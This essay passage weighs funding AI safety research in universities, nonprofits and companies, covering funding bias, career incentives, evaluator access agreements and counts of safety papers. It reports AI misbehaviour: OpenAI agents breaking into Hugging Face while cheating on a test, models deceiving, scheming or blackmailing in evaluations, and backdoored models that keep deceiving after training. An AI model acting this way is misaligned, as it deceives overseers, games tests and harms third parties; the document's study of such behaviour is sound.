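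The quick measure became standard, even among researchers without company money. In 1989, a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Morganroth held the same views on method before and after companies began to fund him, so he could honestly say that the money hadn't changed his mind.

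To show that selection alone could produce such a result, Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 perfectly honest researchers who choose between a drug and no treatment. No treatment is slightly better, with a success rate of 50% against 45% for the drug. Each round runs as follows:

1. Each researcher tests whichever option she currently thinks is better, normally in 50 to 100 trials.
2. She updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, using her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to.
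3. With a probability of 2%, one researcher leaves. A newcomer takes her place and copies the methods of someone already in the field, most probably someone productive.

Researchers differ in their methods, so the success rates they measure vary at random around the true ones. The company funds anyone whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than a few percentage points. With a margin of three points, it funds anyone who would measure a rate above 48%. The funding pays for 20 or 100 extra trials per round, depending on the run.

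In the simulation, company funding made the community less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding strengthened this effect. Funding had no such effect when everyone used the same method, because the company had no one to favour. Differences in method sometimes led the community to the wrong answer even without a company. A public agency could also make matters worse if it rewarded the most productive researchers and counted industry-funded work towards their productivity.

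These results depend on strong assumptions. The simulated researchers never change their methods, and they accept each other's results without asking whether a method makes the drug look better than it is. Real scientists do argue about methods, and several industry-funded cardiologists helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. So the model shows that selection can mislead a field of honest researchers, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

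AI safety seems to have enough variety in its methods for company funding to favor some over others. One researcher might test a model with a fixed list of dangerous questions, while another spends weeks trying to break its safeguards. The fixed list is cheaper and quicker to publish, but it probably finds fewer problems. If companies gave more support to the first researcher, the field's findings would become more reassuring, even if she believed in her method completely.

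### Why students are more exposed than professors

In Holman and Bruner's model, newcomers carry a funder's preferences into the next generation of researchers, and in a university most newcomers are doctoral students. Krueger hopes that the number of safety researchers will multiply as each trains others, but this would also spread their methods and assumptions, including any that reflect a funder's preferences.

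When a company withdraws a grant, tenure protects the professor but not her student. He may lose his research assistantship and, if the company also supplied free computing, the means to finish his thesis. He probably had no say in accepting the money. A professor who would willingly offend a company if only she were at risk may hesitate when her students could suffer.

*Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022) warns of a "chilling effect" from the power industry can hold over academic careers. It also recommends that universities stop counting company grants as a sign of good performance. Where universities do count these grants, an adviser without tenure has an extra reason to seek and keep company money.

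Students also form ties to companies. A summer internship gives a student money, computing power and a possible reference, and he may hope to return to the same company after graduating. Even without a threat, he may wonder how a hostile paper would look to the people who might hire him. When the Abdallas looked for company ties in professors' careers, they included graduate funding and internships. They thought that repeated friendly contact with a company's view of ethics could make that view seem natural, though they did not suggest that a scholarship consciously biases someone ten years later.

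A student who wants to join a company's safety team may impress it by finding a serious flaw in its model, but he has less reason to argue that the company should not build the model at all. Company ties do not silence everyone. Mohamed Abdalla had interned at Google when he co-wrote the critique. Most of his funding came from the Canadian government, the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI institute in Toronto that gets about a third of its money from industry, so no single company could have cut off his funding.

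### How academic careers narrow research without company money

Academics would still be under pressure to publish even if companies gave universities no money. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The role of academia in AI Safety* suggested that this pressure might narrow safety research. Researchers might favor work they can do with current systems over uncertain longer-term work. They might also pick subproblems they can solve quickly, and improve their scores on those without coming to understand the core difficulty.

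Simple arithmetic shows why a sensible student might choose short projects. In five years she could finish ten six-month projects, or two that take two and a half years each. If she submits each paper once, to a conference that accepts one in four, the short projects give her a 94% chance of at least one acceptance and the long ones 44%. In reality she could resubmit rejected papers, and a longer project may produce a better paper. Still, the long projects leave her with much less to show if they fail, and she may need several papers to get a job.

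Reviewers add to the pressure because they can judge a familiar problem more easily than a new one. They can compare a higher score on an accepted test with earlier results, but they have less to check in a paper arguing that the test measures the wrong thing, or in one about how to control systems that do not exist yet. They may have good reasons to reject such papers, but the rejections can still leave fewer people working on those questions.

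The post's author saw much of this as a virtue. He argued that publishing forces researchers to offer concrete solutions to specific problems, and that without it the field risks "building castles in the air". He accepted that academics would sometimes pursue the measure instead of the goal, but thought this better than having no way to measure progress. Another participant doubted that anyone could usefully simplify problems in a field that still lacks agreed foundations, since finding the right simplification may be the hardest part. Both seem right about different problems. Universities can probably work well on a question such as how to detect a known type of deception in a model, but less well on one that nobody yet knows how to state.

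Academic incentives can also work against companies. Kumar argues that philosophy journals are far more likely to accept a paper that criticises AI than one that praises it, and that grants also go to people who can point to ethical problems. AI also threatens academics' own work and status. He thinks these pressures bias the field much more than company money does, and that a few industry-funded enthusiasts only make it slightly less one-sided.

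Callender replied, in the comments on his post with O'Connor, that even a minority of papers or researchers can have a large effect. Public and nonprofit sources provided most of the money for the research linking tobacco to lung cancer, yet the industry's smaller body of work still did great damage. A handful of scientists also greatly influenced climate change denial. This is a good answer to the claim that company money is harmless when most papers are critical, but it doesn't address Kumar's other point, that a researcher can be free of companies and still feel pressure to reach a particular conclusion.

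Public or charitable money can replace a company's grant, but it doesn't remove publication incentives, because a student who receives it still has to satisfy reviewers. Another commenter on the forum post suspected that if a donor endowed a professorship in AI safety, the university would take the money, let the professor carry on as before and add the words "AGI safety" to press releases. He preferred to judge projects individually, and thought some suited universities well and others terribly.

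## The case for seeking independence elsewhere, or for working inside a company

A funder who accepts these criticisms of universities may still want independent safety research and pay for it elsewhere. Nonprofits and government institutes are also separate from AI companies, and their staff don't need five years of training or a run of accepted papers to keep their jobs. Other people would give up independence because they think a safety researcher can do more good at the company that trains the models. Both groups tend to believe that AI is developing too fast and too secretively for a doctoral student to have much effect on it.

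### Why researchers started nonprofits

After three years at OpenAI, Beth Barnes left in 2022 to found METR. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she thought a neutral third party should develop tests for AI models. She had also been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, and expected to argue for safety more effectively from outside. Krueger gave a similar reason for choosing a university, but Barnes gained her freedom to criticise by starting her own organisation.

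Marius Hobbhahn was still writing a doctoral thesis on machine learning at Tübingen when he co-founded Apollo Research in May 2023. Soon afterwards he argued that the field needed many more organisations, because the existing ones were turning away capable people. He guessed that there were between 2 and 20 times as many such people as places for them, depending on how high the bar was set. He based this on applications he had seen and conversations with others who were hiring, and he admitted that as a founder he was biased. He thought independent research was no substitute, because few people with families or established careers would take the risk, and most people work better in a team. He also told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in the rest of the world.

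Hobbhahn wanted more paid jobs and faster results. These reasons have little to do with independence from companies, and a university with enough money could supply at least some of the jobs.

Adam Gleave, who founded the nonprofit FAR.AI, told Transformer that computer science departments are not set up to provide the computing power and expensive engineers that a leading model requires. Yet he has written one of the fullest defences of doctorates in AI safety. He thinks a doctorate is usually the best way to become a "research lead", someone who comes up with research ideas and judges which are worth pursuing. Testing an idea may take a student six months, but an experienced adviser can often tell her within a week whether it is promising, so she learns much faster. Nonprofits such as Redwood, Apollo and METR often give new staff a fixed agenda, and their researchers may be too junior to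 be good mentors. Gleave accepts that most safety jobs don't need a doctorate, and that doing one looks unattractive if transformative AI is less than five years away.

On Gleave's view, a person might train at a university and then do her most useful work outside it. A funder could therefore pay for doctorates and still expect nonprofits to do most of the independent testing.

### What a nonprofit or government institute can do that a student can't

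A doctoral student usually does most of the work on her own project. Apollo Research added five full-time staff in the second half of 2024, according to its *18 Month Update* (2024). By then it had partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the company and Apollo developed tests for "scheming", in which a model pretends to share its makers' goals while secretly pursuing others, and tried an early method of reducing it. A student could design similar tests for a released model, but she would rarely have a company's researchers working with her.

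Nonprofits can also respond quickly to events. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood investigated, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts, and published their findings in August. A student can post a paper online just as fast, but she could not have gone into OpenAI's offices to investigate, and she would still need to turn the work into a conference paper to get much credit for it.

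That speed limited the investigation. The investigators had only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

A government institute has some of the same advantages and is closer to the people who make policy. In *Reflections on AISI*, the departing chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute recalls that within days of arriving he was advising on the wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies. He also says the institute's technical research informs policy more directly than is usual, though much of this happens out of sight. When the institute began to study how to contain an AI system that might be working against its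 users, no company had such defences, so the institute's staff had to invent some and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring of this kind.

The institute also tests models in cooperation with companies. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes one such project as part of an ongoing collaboration with Anthropic.

### What companies ask for in return

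These partnerships give outsiders much better means of doing research, but only with the company's consent. Academic independence, as defined at the start, is freedom from needing such consent, so an evaluator who gains access may lose some independence.

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, examine its models and safeguards. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms for Apollo in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Under those terms, six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months, with access to unreleased models and training data, and Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee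 only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

These are better terms than a company's own researchers normally get. But Mother Jones points out that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, and OpenAI can also withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons. Thezvi welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo had argued in September that outside testing needs such access to be meaningful, because a test of the finished model can miss problems that arise earlier in development.

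The right to publish had already been disputed. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval of whole reports. A student with only black-box access sees far less than these evaluators, but she doesn't have to negotiate over what she can publish.

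Evaluators also need money. Apollo's leaders said in 2024 that fundraising took up much of their time. In January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, saying that it could not meet the growing demand for its work as a nonprofit (Apollo Research, 2026). It now has investors and a team that develops tools for monitoring AI agents, and it wants its first customers to include companies at the forefront of building or using such agents. It may therefore sell products to companies whose models it tests. To protect its mission, Apollo has given a board seat to Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement.

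Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators signed an open letter arguing that evaluators who work inside a company should have no other significant business with it. Anthropic's first choice for this role was Accenture, a consultancy that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic.

### The case for working inside a company

Krueger conceded that insiders have more influence, and people who replied to *AI x-risk reduction* gave him several other reasons to prefer industry. One expected to do better and faster research there, and thought early research mattered more than later work. They also noted that someone on a company salary could donate much more to good causes.

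Another person thought a tenure-track job at a top university was much harder to get than a research job at a company. Someone answered that the preparation for the two is nearly the same, so a person who fails to become a professor can still join a company. That makes the academic route less risky for the student, but a funder who wants independent researchers would be paying to train many people who end up at companies.

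A third commenter asked about research that depends on large models. One idea for supervising advanced AI is to have two systems debate in front of a human judge, which is hard to test without good language models. A professor in such a field might accomplish little directly and have most of her effect through students who leave for companies. Krueger suggested that she could work with companies or press governments for money, and he was more hopeful than most about research on small, simplified problems. The objection is weaker now that anyone can pay to use capable models, but it still applies to research on how companies train them. A lack of computing power can also limit more ordinary projects. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, written by someone who quit a doctorate, describes regularly dropping ideas for this reason.

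Companies might be better than universities at training people, which would undercut Krueger's main argument for academia. In the discussion of Gleave's essay, one person said that academia was the only system that could produce good researchers at scale over the next few years. Another offered to bet that companies would train many more alignment researchers than universities. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic often hire people without doctorates and that those people get at least some mentoring. Someone who had joined OpenAI without any degree confirmed that his manager mentored him, but warned against generalising from his unusual case. Another participant, with friends at Google and DeepMind, doubted that those companies were natural places to turn beginners into researchers.

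*We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* predicts the opposite, that the number of safety researchers will grow faster in academia than in companies. Nobody in either discussion had much data, and the two sides may have been counting different things, since companies can hire many people whom universities have already partly trained.

### What an insider can see and say

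People who favour company jobs often argue that an insider can steer the company or, if that fails, warn the public. The forum post that advised software engineers never to work at a leading AI company disputes both claims. Companies know that secrets leak, so they will probably reserve the most important information for senior staff. Some of them already say privately that they would speak out about an imminent danger, and a new recruit is unlikely to see more than they do. Transformer reports that access also varies within companies, and some employees say they have little more than academics do.

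A whistleblower can also usually act only once, because even if the law protects her job, the company can keep her away from sensitive work afterwards. She has to decide which evidence is worth her one chance, and may wait until it is too late. Evidence that alarms her may not convince a legislator who lacks the technical background. Smaller disclosures may carry risks too. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three researchers recently dismissed from OpenAI believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, though OpenAI disputes this.

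These objections are weaker when someone joins a company mainly to do research. One critic of the advice against company jobs argued that it assumes the companies' safety work will fail. If the companies can make advanced AI safe, the good a safety researcher does there would far outweigh any help she gives to AI development generally. This disagreement is mostly about how hard the technical problem is and has little to do with a researcher's independence.

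The UK institute's departing chief scientist left DeepMind for the institute in 2023. At the time, he thought that most of the safety research he cared about fitted better inside a company, a view he now calls "a bad take". He still thinks some work goes most smoothly there, such as research that needs full-scale training runs or complete access to the inner workings of the most advanced models. But he says people at companies easily come to see this as the important work, and that habit and groupthink keep them to a fairly narrow range of strategies. He is leaving government to start a nonprofit. His change of mind is good evidence for independent research, though not especially for universities.

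### A small community reviewing its own work

The nonprofits also have a groupthink problem. Transformer describes a community in which researchers, funders and company staff often share offices, homes and romantic relationships. METR has hired former company staff, as well as people from Coefficient Giving and other organisations close to it. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled these ties in good faith. Even so, an evaluator may find it awkward to publish a harsh report about a company where her friends work, and outsiders may suspect that she held back.

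Outside review is also weak. Many researchers publish mainly on LessWrong, an online forum, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, people must earn the trust of existing members, usually by posting good work on LessWrong; a job in the field is not enough. When Krueger asked researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual venues, they said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write machine learning papers, or were too busy. Some academics who study language complain that, as a result, newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, keep rediscovering existing methods.

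The most detailed criticism of this kind concerns research on scheming. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers collected such anecdotes without asking how often they would occur by chance. Another chimpanzee, Nim, produced a 16-sign "sentence" that was mostly a repeated request for an orange. The psychologist Herb Terrace later reviewed recordings of Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs.

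Summerfield and colleagues, who all worked at the UK AI Security Institute, see four similar faults in scheming research:

- It relies on anecdotes. In one famous case, GPT-4 reportedly tried to hire and deceive a worker on the website TaskRabbit, but a researcher had suggested the website and did the browsing.
- Many studies lack adequate controls. In one, a model gave wrong answers when researchers told it to, which may show only that models follow instructions.
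- It has no clear theory of what would count as scheming. A model that wavers between finishing a task and obeying an order to shut down may simply have received contradictory instructions.
- Researchers describe models as "pretending" or "willing" to do harm when a duller explanation would do.

They add that a small, overlapping group wrote most of these papers and that its members already believed very powerful AI might be near. They also note that none of the main studies they cite seemed to have gone through formal peer review. They want better evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

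A researcher who had worked on four of the papers welcomed the criticism and agreed with much of it. He accepted that measuring how often a model will misbehave requires good controls, but said that some studies have a different purpose. If a company claims that its model always follows certain rules, one counterexample refutes the claim, however contrived the situation. He also defended words such as "pretending", because a model can play a character that has beliefs and goals, and users mostly deal with that character. He objected to the claim that his team had "admitted" in supplementary material that one scenario was artificial, since they had said so prominently. In that study, models threatened to reveal a fictional employee's affair. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, said in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that he had set out to make a shocking demonstration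 to educate people about the risks.

The defence works for studies that only try to find a failure, but readers can easily mistake those for estimates of how models normally behave. The confusion also does political damage. David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI adviser, said the critique showed that such tests were "effectively designed to grab headlines". A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company, without anyone intending it, which makes the underlying worry harder to dismiss. But the earlier studies may still be wrong about how often models act this way.

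University training might have prevented some of these faults. In the discussion of Gleave's essay, one participant complained that many doctorates teach bad methods and sometimes reward fraud. Another, who sympathised with much of this, replied that a doctorate still trains students to compare results with a baseline, repeat experiments and report uncertainty, and that safety researchers without that training often omit these steps. Better controls would help any employer, so this is a reason to value academic training but not, by itself, academic independence. The critique came from a government institute, so outsiders can also check the field's work from outside universities.

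### Where the three views disagree

Supporters of university training, those who think it has lost its independence and those who would look elsewhere disagree on five factual questions:

1. **Do university researchers study what AI companies neglect?** Supporters expect them to. Sceptics think that funders and reviewers push them towards the same topics, and others would expect nonprofits and government institutes to fill the gaps sooner.
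2. **Does company funding change academic research, and can rules or other funders protect it?** If it changes little, or if disclosure and public money can limit the damage, the sceptics' main objection loses much of its force.
3. **Can university researchers evaluate and criticise AI companies?** A lot depends on how much they can discover through black-box access, and on whether companies punish them for it.
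4. **Do policymakers and the public trust academics more than company researchers?** They may care more about inside knowledge, or trust a nonprofit or government institute just as much.
5. **Do people trained in universities stay independent?** If most of them join AI companies and stop criticising them, a funder is mainly paying to train the companies' staff.

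## Do university researchers study what AI companies neglect?

Supporters of university training expect professors and students to work on safety problems that companies have reason to avoid. Three counts of published papers give some idea of whether this happens. The counts can't include safety work that companies don't publish, and there may be a lot of it.

### What companies left out

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts into eleven topics the 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper was counted if it appeared on a company's website or its first author worked at the company.

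Four topics accounted for 69 of the 80 papers. Of these, 31 were on better ways of using human judgements to train models, 19 on interpretability, 10 on keeping systems reliable on unusual or hostile inputs, and 9 on testing models for dangerous abilities. Two papers dealt with "safety by design", the attempt to build AI on principles that make it easier to prove safe. One dealt with model organisms, which are models researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour. No paper was mainly about multi-agent safety, the risks that arise when AI systems interact with each other. None dealt with control, which means preventing a model from doing harm even if it is working against its developer.

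Delaney and colleagues explain this pattern by how much work on each topic helps a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. Training on human feedback makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to offend, so a company has good reason to pay for it. A model organism does little for the product and may alarm the public. It also creates a legal risk, because a court may be more likely to find a company negligent if its own researchers had shown how its models could go wrong. When systems from several companies interact badly, it is hard to tell which company is at fault, so no single company has much reason to study the problem. Safety by design could take many years and might mean giving up deep learning, the method behind all of today's leading models. Delaney and colleagues expected the last three topics to progress slowly unless governments,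 donors or universities supported them.

Some of the gaps are smaller than they look. DeepMind had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between AI agents, but the search missed it because the title contained none of the right keywords. The study also did not assess how promising each topic was. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute used to be a leading supporter of agent foundations, which tries to define ideas such as agency and optimisation precisely. It has since moved away from the subject because it no longer expected significant results in time. Some topics are neglected because the people who know them best no longer think they are promising, and a funder who pays students to work on whatever companies ignore will fund some of these topics.

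### Six universities and five companies

Delaney and colleagues counted only company papers, so they could not say whether universities were filling the gaps. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six American universities: Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington. They built their sample in four steps:

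1. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, using a public database of research and the websites of OpenAI and Anthropic.
2. They kept papers whose title or abstract contained a word such as "risk", "bias" or "alignment", which removed about half.
3. They asked an OpenAI language model whether each remaining paper was really about safety or reliability. This left 1,178 papers, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies.
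4. The model then put each paper into one of eight categories.

For most results, each organization received credit for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors, so a paper with four authors, two from OpenAI, counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

Company safety work was increasingly concentrated in two of the eight categories: alignment, which means getting models to behave as people want, and testing and evaluation, most of it before release. Companies were paying less attention to bias. Strauss and colleagues' detailed results support the claim that ethics and bias are far more prominent in university research, though their summary goes further and says that only academics now study them. Even the weaker claim strengthens the case for universities, because a biased system for hiring or medical triage often harms people who are not the company's customers and can't take their business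 elsewhere.

Other results are less favorable to universities. About 12% of the universities' papers on generative AI were about safety, compared with about 16% of the companies'. The authors also searched all the generative AI papers, including those not about safety, for words connected with high-risk uses and failures, and found them in 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers. If academic independence freed researchers to study what companies avoid, the difference would probably be larger.

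But the differences in some areas are larger than the average. The table gives the number of papers in each area, adjusted for authorship, and the rate per 1,000 generative AI papers. The rates are calculated from the study's totals of 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers.

| Area | University papers | Per 1,000 | Company papers | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
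| Misinformation | 53 | 15 | 8 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Accuracy, such as invented facts | 28 | 8 | 24 | 16 |
| Influence on users, such as flattery | 16 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

University researchers wrote about misinformation and medicine at well over twice the companies' rate. Companies wrote about accuracy at twice the universities' rate, probably because customers notice when a chatbot makes things up. Excluding papers on accuracy, the overall figures would be about 5% for universities and 3% for companies. But the two groups were almost equal on flattery and persuasion, where a company might profit from a fault in its own product. None of the papers on these two topics dealt with addiction to chatbots or users' relationships with them, although families had already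 sued a chatbot company over such harms.

These counts are rough. The search for medical papers looked for "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it would have missed a paper that mentioned only patients and doctors. It would also have included papers that were not about risk. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers counted as safety research. With numbers as small as 16 and 6, a few misplaced papers could change the comparison.

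Strauss and colleagues attribute much of the gap to researchers' lack of access to company data. Companies can see how millions of people use their chatbots and where the chatbots fail, but they have legal and commercial reasons not to publish what they learn. Professors would be free to publish, but without those records they mostly have to rely on incidents reported in the press, a few collections of old conversations and their own tests of the public products. Chesterman and Loy would like universities to leave the most advanced research to companies and concentrate on judging the quality and reproducibility of research, but they recognise that secret models make this harder. If access is the main obstacle, training more students will do little for research on how people use AI products unless companies also release data.

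People also disagree about which problems deserve attention. Strauss and colleagues think that companies concentrate on alignment partly because of an "x-risk" ideology that puts speculative dangers ahead of present ones. Someone who fears mainly that AI systems will pursue their own goals would be glad that companies work on alignment, and might think academics spend too much time on bias. Readers could therefore take the same figures as evidence that universities correct the companies' priorities or that the universities' own priorities are worse.

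University papers on generative AI also get less attention, averaging 22 citations each compared with 78 for company papers. On safety, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. The real gap may be larger, since the sample seems to lack an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations. Citations partly reflect the fame of a company's products, but they also influence what students read and imitate, so a university researcher can cover a neglected topic and still have little effect on what others study.

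### What the main conferences accept

A larger count covers many more universities. In 2026 an online tracker of safety research used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The model labelled 2,328 of them as AI safety. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 (nine papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers, before NeurIPS had announced its decisions). A student who wants to publish on safety is in a much better position today than when Krueger's colleagues thought the subject fringe.

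Four topics account for 73% of these papers: interpretability (657), training models to be aligned (457), resisting hostile inputs (298) and attacking models to find their faults (286). Only 45 papers were on multi-agent safety, 27 on agent foundations, 9 on control and 5 on model organisms. The categories differ from those of Delaney and colleagues, but the most and least studied topics are much the same.

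Company authors alone can't explain why there are so many more papers on interpretability than on multi-agent safety. Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 of the 2,328 papers, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51. Even if these were 232 separate papers, all about interpretability, that would leave 425 interpretability papers without an author from any of the three companies, more than nine times the total for multi-agent safety.

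Publication incentives probably explain part of the concentration. Delaney and colleagues noted in 2024 that interpretability suits universities because researchers can do it on smaller models and turn the results into papers. Companies were also doing a great deal of it. Researchers may instead think that interpretability is the most promising topic. Either way, most academics have not used their freedom to choose a different topic from the companies.

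Conference counts show only what reviewers accepted. Suppose researchers submit 100 papers on interpretability and 20 on agent foundations, and reviewers accept 30 of the first and 2 of the second. The programme then contains 15 times as many interpretability papers, although researchers wrote only 5 times as many. A funder can't tell from accepted papers whether students avoid a topic, which more fellowships might help with, or reviewers dislike it, which calls for new journals or better reviewers. The count also leaves out workshop papers, reports, blog posts and papers posted online but never submitted anywhere. Much safety research appears only in these forms, particularly work on newer topics such as control.

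Automatic classification also adds errors. Only about one paper in 24 is a safety paper by the tracker's definition, so mislabeling even a small share of the others would noticeably inflate the count. If the model mistakenly labeled 1% of the other 53,466 papers as safety papers, it would add about 535 false ones, almost a quarter of the reported total. Each safety paper also gets only one topic, so a paper that uses interpretability to detect deception might count under interpretability and make research on deception look rarer than it is. Some of the growth may also reflect a change in wording, if authors now write "safety" in abstracts where they would once have written "reliability".

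The tracker also puts fairness and ethics in a separate class, outside its 2,328 safety papers. Strauss and colleagues found that universities differed most from companies in this area, so a definition of safety that excludes bias will make the two look more alike than one that includes it. The tracker's makers have published the model's reasoning for every safety paper, so readers can check the doubtful cases.

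### Job security and risky research

Perhaps academics choose safe topics because most don't yet have secure jobs. If so, tenure should make them bolder. A 2025 study of American universities tested this by following more than 12,000 professors in 15 disciplines before and after they got tenure. Publication rates rose steeply during the probationary years and peaked just before tenure. Afterwards, output stayed high in laboratory subjects such as biology and chemistry, but fell substantially in subjects such as mathematics and sociology.

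After tenure, professors increasingly produced novel, high-risk research, but fewer of their papers became highly cited. Researchers compared professors at the same career stage who had got tenure in different years, to separate the effect of tenure from that of ageing, and found that the changes followed the year of tenure. This is good evidence that job security affects what people work on, but universities do not award tenure at random, and professors who do more novel work are not necessarily more willing to study something a company would prefer to leave alone. The drop in highly cited papers may be partly because risky projects often fail and partly because some professors work less hard once their jobs are safe.

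The result is discouraging for doctoral students, who are entering the period when pressure to publish increases. Even a student who becomes a professor straight after a doctorate of typical length might wait almost 13 years for the security of tenure, which seems to encourage risk-taking. A tenured adviser can choose a risky topic for her group long before then, but her students would bear most of the risk.

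A funder can also give researchers some security through the terms of a grant. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding biologists in American universities. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a charity, supports scientists over long periods and tolerates early failure. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency, last three to five years, have more specific aims and stop at once if they are not renewed.

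In an early draft described by MIT News, the authors followed the work of 73 scientists until 2006. These scientists had received HHMI support in 1993, 1994 or 1995. The authors compared them with 393 winners of early-career prizes and 92 holders of special NIH grants for very promising projects. The published version uses a single comparison group. The authors measured success by how often scientists published papers among the most cited 5% or 1% in their fields. They also checked how often scientists began using new keywords, as a sign that they had moved to new subjects.

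Azoulay and colleagues found that HHMI scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than similar scientists with NIH grants, and were more inclined to explore new subjects. Tenure, by contrast, was associated with more novelty but fewer highly cited papers. One possible reason for the difference is that HHMI scientists could fail for a while but still had to show good results eventually. But HHMI chose them because they were exceptional, and statistical adjustment may not remove every difference between them and the comparison group. Results from 73 leading biologists are also a poor guide to what an ordinary computer science student would do.

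Neither study compares researchers who depend on a company with researchers who don't. HHMI and the NIH are both independent of AI companies, yet the terms of their grants seem to have led scientists to do different work. A funder who wants unusual safety research should therefore consider how long the money lasts and what happens after a failure, as well as whether the money comes from industry. For a student, the nearest equivalent to HHMI support would be a fellowship that covers the whole doctorate and doesn't depend on publishing papers in the first few years. She could still face a hiring committee that counts her papers when she finishes. A donor could also support a researcher at a nonprofit on similar terms.

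### Where some safety topics began

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a good example of important research that began in a university and that companies had little commercial reason to start. Dylan Hadfield-Menell developed it as a doctoral student at Berkeley with Stuart Russell and two other professors. The AI system tries to do what a person wants without knowing in advance what that is, so it has a reason to ask questions, watch the person and accept correction, and less reason to take power from them. Delaney and colleagues list it among the methods for reducing power-seeking, a topic on which the three companies published only three papers in two and a half years. They suggest that companies hold back because some of these methods would make AI systems less capable and less valuable. This is the kind of work that supporters of university training hope for, but companies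 have mostly trained their models in other ways, so it isn't clear how much safer this research has made those models.

Research on bias in facial analysis also began partly in a university. Joy Buolamwini, a student at MIT, and Timnit Gebru, who was then at Microsoft, showed in 2018 that commercial systems, including Microsoft's, made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Gebru thus helped expose a fault in her employer's product, but the project had started with Buolamwini, who didn't need Microsoft's permission.

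Other topics started inside companies. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind did the best-known early work on training AI from human preferences in 2017, and thought of it as a safety method. It later made chatbots much more useful, which gave every company a reason to adopt it. Research on model organisms is harder to explain by companies' incentives. Delaney and colleagues thought the topic commercially unattractive, yet they credit researchers at Anthropic with pioneering it. In one Anthropic study, models that had been trained to deceive generally kept deceiving after standard safety training. Some company researchers evidently care enough about a problem to work on it even when the work doesn't improve the product, at least if their managers agree.

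Credit often belongs to more than one kind of institution. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, described the problem of extracting a model's knowledge when its answers contradict it. The next year Collin Burns, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and his colleagues published a method for finding such knowledge inside a model. Researchers at Google DeepMind then tested methods of this kind and argued that they may detect some other prominent feature of the text instead.

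Universities had a smaller part in the rise of control. In December 2023, researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, published the paper that defined the approach. When Delaney and colleagues wrote, they knew of no other paper explicitly about control. They predicted that companies would adopt it if outsiders showed that it was promising, and OpenAI and Anthropic did so after the UK AI Security Institute worked on it. A student who started a doctorate on control when Redwood's paper appeared would now be about halfway through.

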